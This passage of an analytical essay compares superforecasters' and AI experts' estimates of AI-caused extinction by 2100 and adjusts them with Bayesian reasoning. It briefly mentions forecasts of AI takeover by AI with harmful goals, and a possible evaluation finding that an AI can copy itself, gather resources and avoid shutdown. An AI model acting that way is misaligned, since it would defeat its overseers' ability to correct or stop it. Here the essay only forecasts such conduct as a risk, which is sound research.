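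Later evidence suggests that some sceptics' low estimates depend little on an expectation of slow progress in AI's abilities. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study from April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

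At the end of the study, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, while the worried group's was 20%. The study counted either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. But both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Powerful AI meant AI that was better than humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

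FRI asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

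These sceptics' estimates rely on slow change, but mainly in how much power AI will have rather than in what it can do. The tournament's test results are poor evidence of how quickly AI will gain power, especially since economic effects have so far lagged test scores. If AI gained power faster than the sceptics expect, their estimates could rise a lot. They gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, not far from the worried group's 40%, and spread it more evenly over that period. However, severe harm here includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery.

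FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so the sceptics don't represent all superforecasters. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% was also lower than the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%.

Forecasters who expect slow AI progress don't always give low estimates of risk. Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, forecast the MATH record for Steinhardt and thought it would probably still be below 50.3% in 2026. Yet 13 of its forecasters put the chance of a takeover by AI with the wrong goals by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures, but it is far higher.

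### What faster progress does to the estimate

A rough way to correct for faster progress is to split the risk into two parts and multiply them:

chance of extinction from AI = chance of AGI × chance of extinction if AGI arrives

In the 2022 survey, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. If their 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI assumed that chance of AGI, it implies a 2.9% chance of extinction if AGI arrives (0.38 ÷ 13). By spring 2026, the superforecasters on FRI's LEAP panel gave AGI an 80% chance this century. If the 2.9% stays the same, the new extinction estimate would be 2.3% (0.80 × 2.9%), about six times the old one and close to the experts' 3%. This calculation leaves out extinction caused by AI that falls short of AGI.

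However, these figures aren't directly comparable. The extinction estimate runs to 2100, but the 13% covers only AGI that arrives by 2070. Leaving out the last 30 years understates the chance of AGI and so overstates its implied danger. The 80% figure runs to 2100, but it comes from a different group of superforecasters and uses LEAP's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet, so part of the rise from 13% to 80% reflects a change in the question.

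The result changes a great deal with other figures from the same forecasters.

| Basis for the calculation | Old chance of AGI | New chance of AGI | Extinction if AGI arrives | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070, with the implied risk | 13% | 80% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| AGI by 2070, with the risk stated in the survey | 13% | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100, with the implied risk | 74.8% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

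The middle row is the most useful, because superforecasters stated the 1% directly. Its result, 0.8%, is about three and a half times the 0.225% they gave without any assumption about AGI. The last row matches the dates properly, and the correction there is very small. If the 74.8% that Hadshar reports for Bostrom affirming AGI was the superforecasters' real view, they already expected AGI this century, so the later figure of 80% barely changes the estimate.

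Every row is approximate, because each multiplies or divides group medians, and the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians. If some people think AGI is likely but harmless and others think it is unlikely but deadly, the group medians don't show this pattern.

Faster progress could also raise the risk if AGI arrives, because an earlier arrival leaves more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. In the survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070 at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, an increase of about 0.02 percentage points a year. As a rough estimate, AGI arriving 20 years earlier than they had in mind would, at that rate, raise the 1% to about 1.4%, and the estimate of 0.8% would then rise to about 1.1%.

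The same method raises the experts' estimate too. Multiplying their stated risk of 6% by an 80% chance of AGI gives 4.8%, still six times the superforecasters' 0.8%. Correcting for faster progress therefore leaves most of the gap between the two estimates.

The most uncertain part of the calculation is the chance of extinction if AGI arrives, which none of the 38 resolved questions tests. Slow progress on robustness in the 2021 contest might suggest that safety will lag behind capability, which would raise that chance. But visible progress in capability can also make people more careful, which could lower it. In FRI's 2023 study, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

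### How strongly the four results favour the AI experts

The other half of the argument is about whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters more. A reader who starts by thinking that the two groups' views of AI progress are equally likely to be right should adjust that trust after each result, according to how much probability each group gave it. The experts gave 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters to the result on MATH, 3.5 times as much on MMLU, 2.2 times as much on QuALITY and 3.7 times as much on the Olympiad.

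If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which would give the experts' view a probability of more than 98%. If one development, such as unexpectedly capable language models, caused all four, they would count as only one piece of evidence. The ratio would then be between 2 and 4 to 1, and the probability roughly 70% to 80%.

The truth is probably closer to the lower figure, because all four results depended on language models. If the results amounted to two separate surprises of average size, the ratio would be about 8 to 1.

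Even these ratios may be too high, because FRI's figures are probably the chances of a result at least as high as the actual one. The multiplication is correct only with the chances of the exact result, or of a narrow band around it. In an invented example, the best score is 91%. An expert had given a 25% chance to scores of 90% or more, and a superforecaster had given 7%. But each had given 5% to scores between 90% and 92%, and the rest of the expert's extra probability was on higher scores. The ratio of 25 to 7 strongly favours the expert, although the two forecasts deserve equal credit because they gave the same chance to scores close to the actual one.

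If the forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide, the ratios for the exact scores would be about 1.8 on MATH, 2.3 on MMLU and 1.4 on QuALITY. The Olympiad ratio would stay at 3.7, because that event is an AI gold medal by 2025 rather than an exact score. The product would fall from 65 to about 21, and the ratio for a single shared event could be as low as 1.4.

All these ratios are about views of AI progress. Extinction also depends on human defences, regulation and how AI behaves, and the AI experts' record on test scores is weak evidence of how much they know about these things. A reader who now trusts the experts three times as much on test scores still has to decide how far to extend that trust to their extinction estimates.

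### Accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament

FRI looked for a link between accuracy and beliefs about risk by dividing the participants into four equal groups, from least to most accurate on the resolved short-run questions, and comparing the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The medians should have risen from one group to the next if more accurate forecasters were more worried about AI, and fallen if they were less worried.

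The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

This result doesn't support the superforecasters' low estimate, because the more accurate participants did not give lower estimates of the risk. It doesn't refute the argument for discounting that estimate either, because only about a tenth of the questions used to score accuracy were the four about AI. The two groups' overall scores were also nearly equal, so a strong correlation between accuracy and estimated risk could only have come from differences within each group.

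Luck also makes any real relationship look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and worry about AI is 0.4, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The measured correlation would be about 0.2 (0.4 × √0.25). With all 169 participants, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so researchers would usually detect it. A test that used only the AI questions would be more relevant but much less precise. Only about 40 people answered the question about the largest AI experiment, and with a sample of that size the margin is about 0.3, so a correlation of 0.2 could not be distinguished from zero.

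Before the questions resolved, *way to figure out* (2023) quoted Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, as saying that people who disagreed about the long run didn't disagree much about the next ten years. He said their sense of the danger seemed to come more from almost philosophical beliefs about how risky the world is. If both sides make similar short-run forecasts, the outcomes can't do much to show which is right.

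### Reasons not to favour the experts' estimate

The AI experts also underestimated progress. If underestimating progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' extinction estimate, it is also a reason to raise the experts'. The experts' advantage over the superforecasters may also come partly from specialists' optimism about their own fields, as the climate forecasts suggest.

The experts may also reason differently about the long run than about the short run. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when outcomes are unlikely to embarrass them. But sceptics can keep a mistaken belief just as easily, because nobody will soon be able to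 score an estimate of 0.38% either.

Another measure of skill, how accurately people predicted others' forecasts, supports the low estimates. The table shows the median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 among everyone and among the best-scoring fifth of each group on this measure.

| Group | Everyone | Best at predicting others' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
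| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If this skill is a sign of accuracy about distant events, both groups' estimates should come down. Some evidence links it to accuracy on short-range questions, but none links it to accuracy on long-range ones. The second figure for AI experts comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. These scores are therefore no better a guide to extinction risk than the AI test results.

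### Averages of the two estimates

Someone who doesn't want to choose between the groups can average their estimates. For small probabilities, forecasters often use the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same whether it is from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 10%. With equal weights, the geometric mean is √(0.38 × 3), or about 1.1%. If the experts get three times the weight, it is 0.38^0.25 × 3^0.75, or about 1.8%.

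| Weight on AI experts : superforecasters | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 : 1 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 65 : 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The ordinary average better suits someone who thinks one group is right and the other is wrong. If there is a 75% chance that the correct probability is 3% and a 25% chance that it is 0.38%, the overall probability is 2.3%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups have useful but imperfect information.

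The AI results justify a weight of about three to one if they count as one event and if accuracy in forecasting test scores carries over fully to forecasting extinction. The second condition is doubtful, so a weight between one to one and three to one is easier to defend. Using the geometric mean, that range gives an estimate of roughly 1% to 2%, which is three to five times the superforecasters' figure.

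However much a reader discounts the superforecasters, the average can't rise above 3%, so this argument from the tournament's results doesn't support a figure like Dickens's 50%. Someone who believes a figure that high needs other reasons, such as a belief that AI systems will probably have harmful goals.

For some decisions, the difference between 0.38% and 2% may not matter. When FRI asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Many sceptics in the 2023 study also found their own low estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

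### From short-range skill to forecasts for 2100

The argument assumes that accuracy over two or three years is correlated with accuracy over 78. Dickens doubts this for every group. He cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones, and an analysis showing that Metaculus forecasts are less accurate when the outcome is further away.

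A little evidence comes from shorter periods. *Long range subjective probability* examined geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage.

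This gives some support to the AI experts, since they had an advantage on the AI questions. But the spread of nuclear weapons is a slow process with many past cases to learn from, and there are no past cases of human extinction. Evidence from other fields doesn't favour specialists in general either. A search by technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compared specialists directly with skilled generalists, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

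Forecasting very small probabilities is a separate problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. A forecaster who is good at telling 40% from 60% may be unable to tell 0.4% from 3%.

Other published estimates vary enough to make this a serious concern. Dickens notes that forecasters on one Metaculus question gave human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while forecasts on a series of related questions implied a 12.16% chance that at least 95% of humanity would die. Metaculus's own adjusted forecast for the series was 3.66%. The death of at least 95% of humanity is more likely than extinction, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to extinction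 or similar disempowerment caused by loss of control over AI than to the same outcome caused by AI for any reason, even though the second includes the first. Inconsistencies this large could easily outweigh a correction based on four test results.

### Evidence that would change forecasters' minds

The tournament's organisers knew they lacked good short-term indicators. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the field as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". FRI has since tried to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the danger. For example, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues produced 75 such questions for *Conditional Trees* after interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

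In the 2023 study, questions about progress in many AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be poor questions of this kind. Rosenberg says the tournament had already shown that participants' disagreement about AI's impact didn't depend on benchmark scores. People can be wrong about what should change their minds, but these findings make it less likely that sceptics were relying on low scores.

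One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for the median pair of participants, because sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. They would lower an estimate of 0.1% only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen, but raise it to about 1% if it did. That tenfold increase is more than any of the calculations from the tournament's test results can justify.
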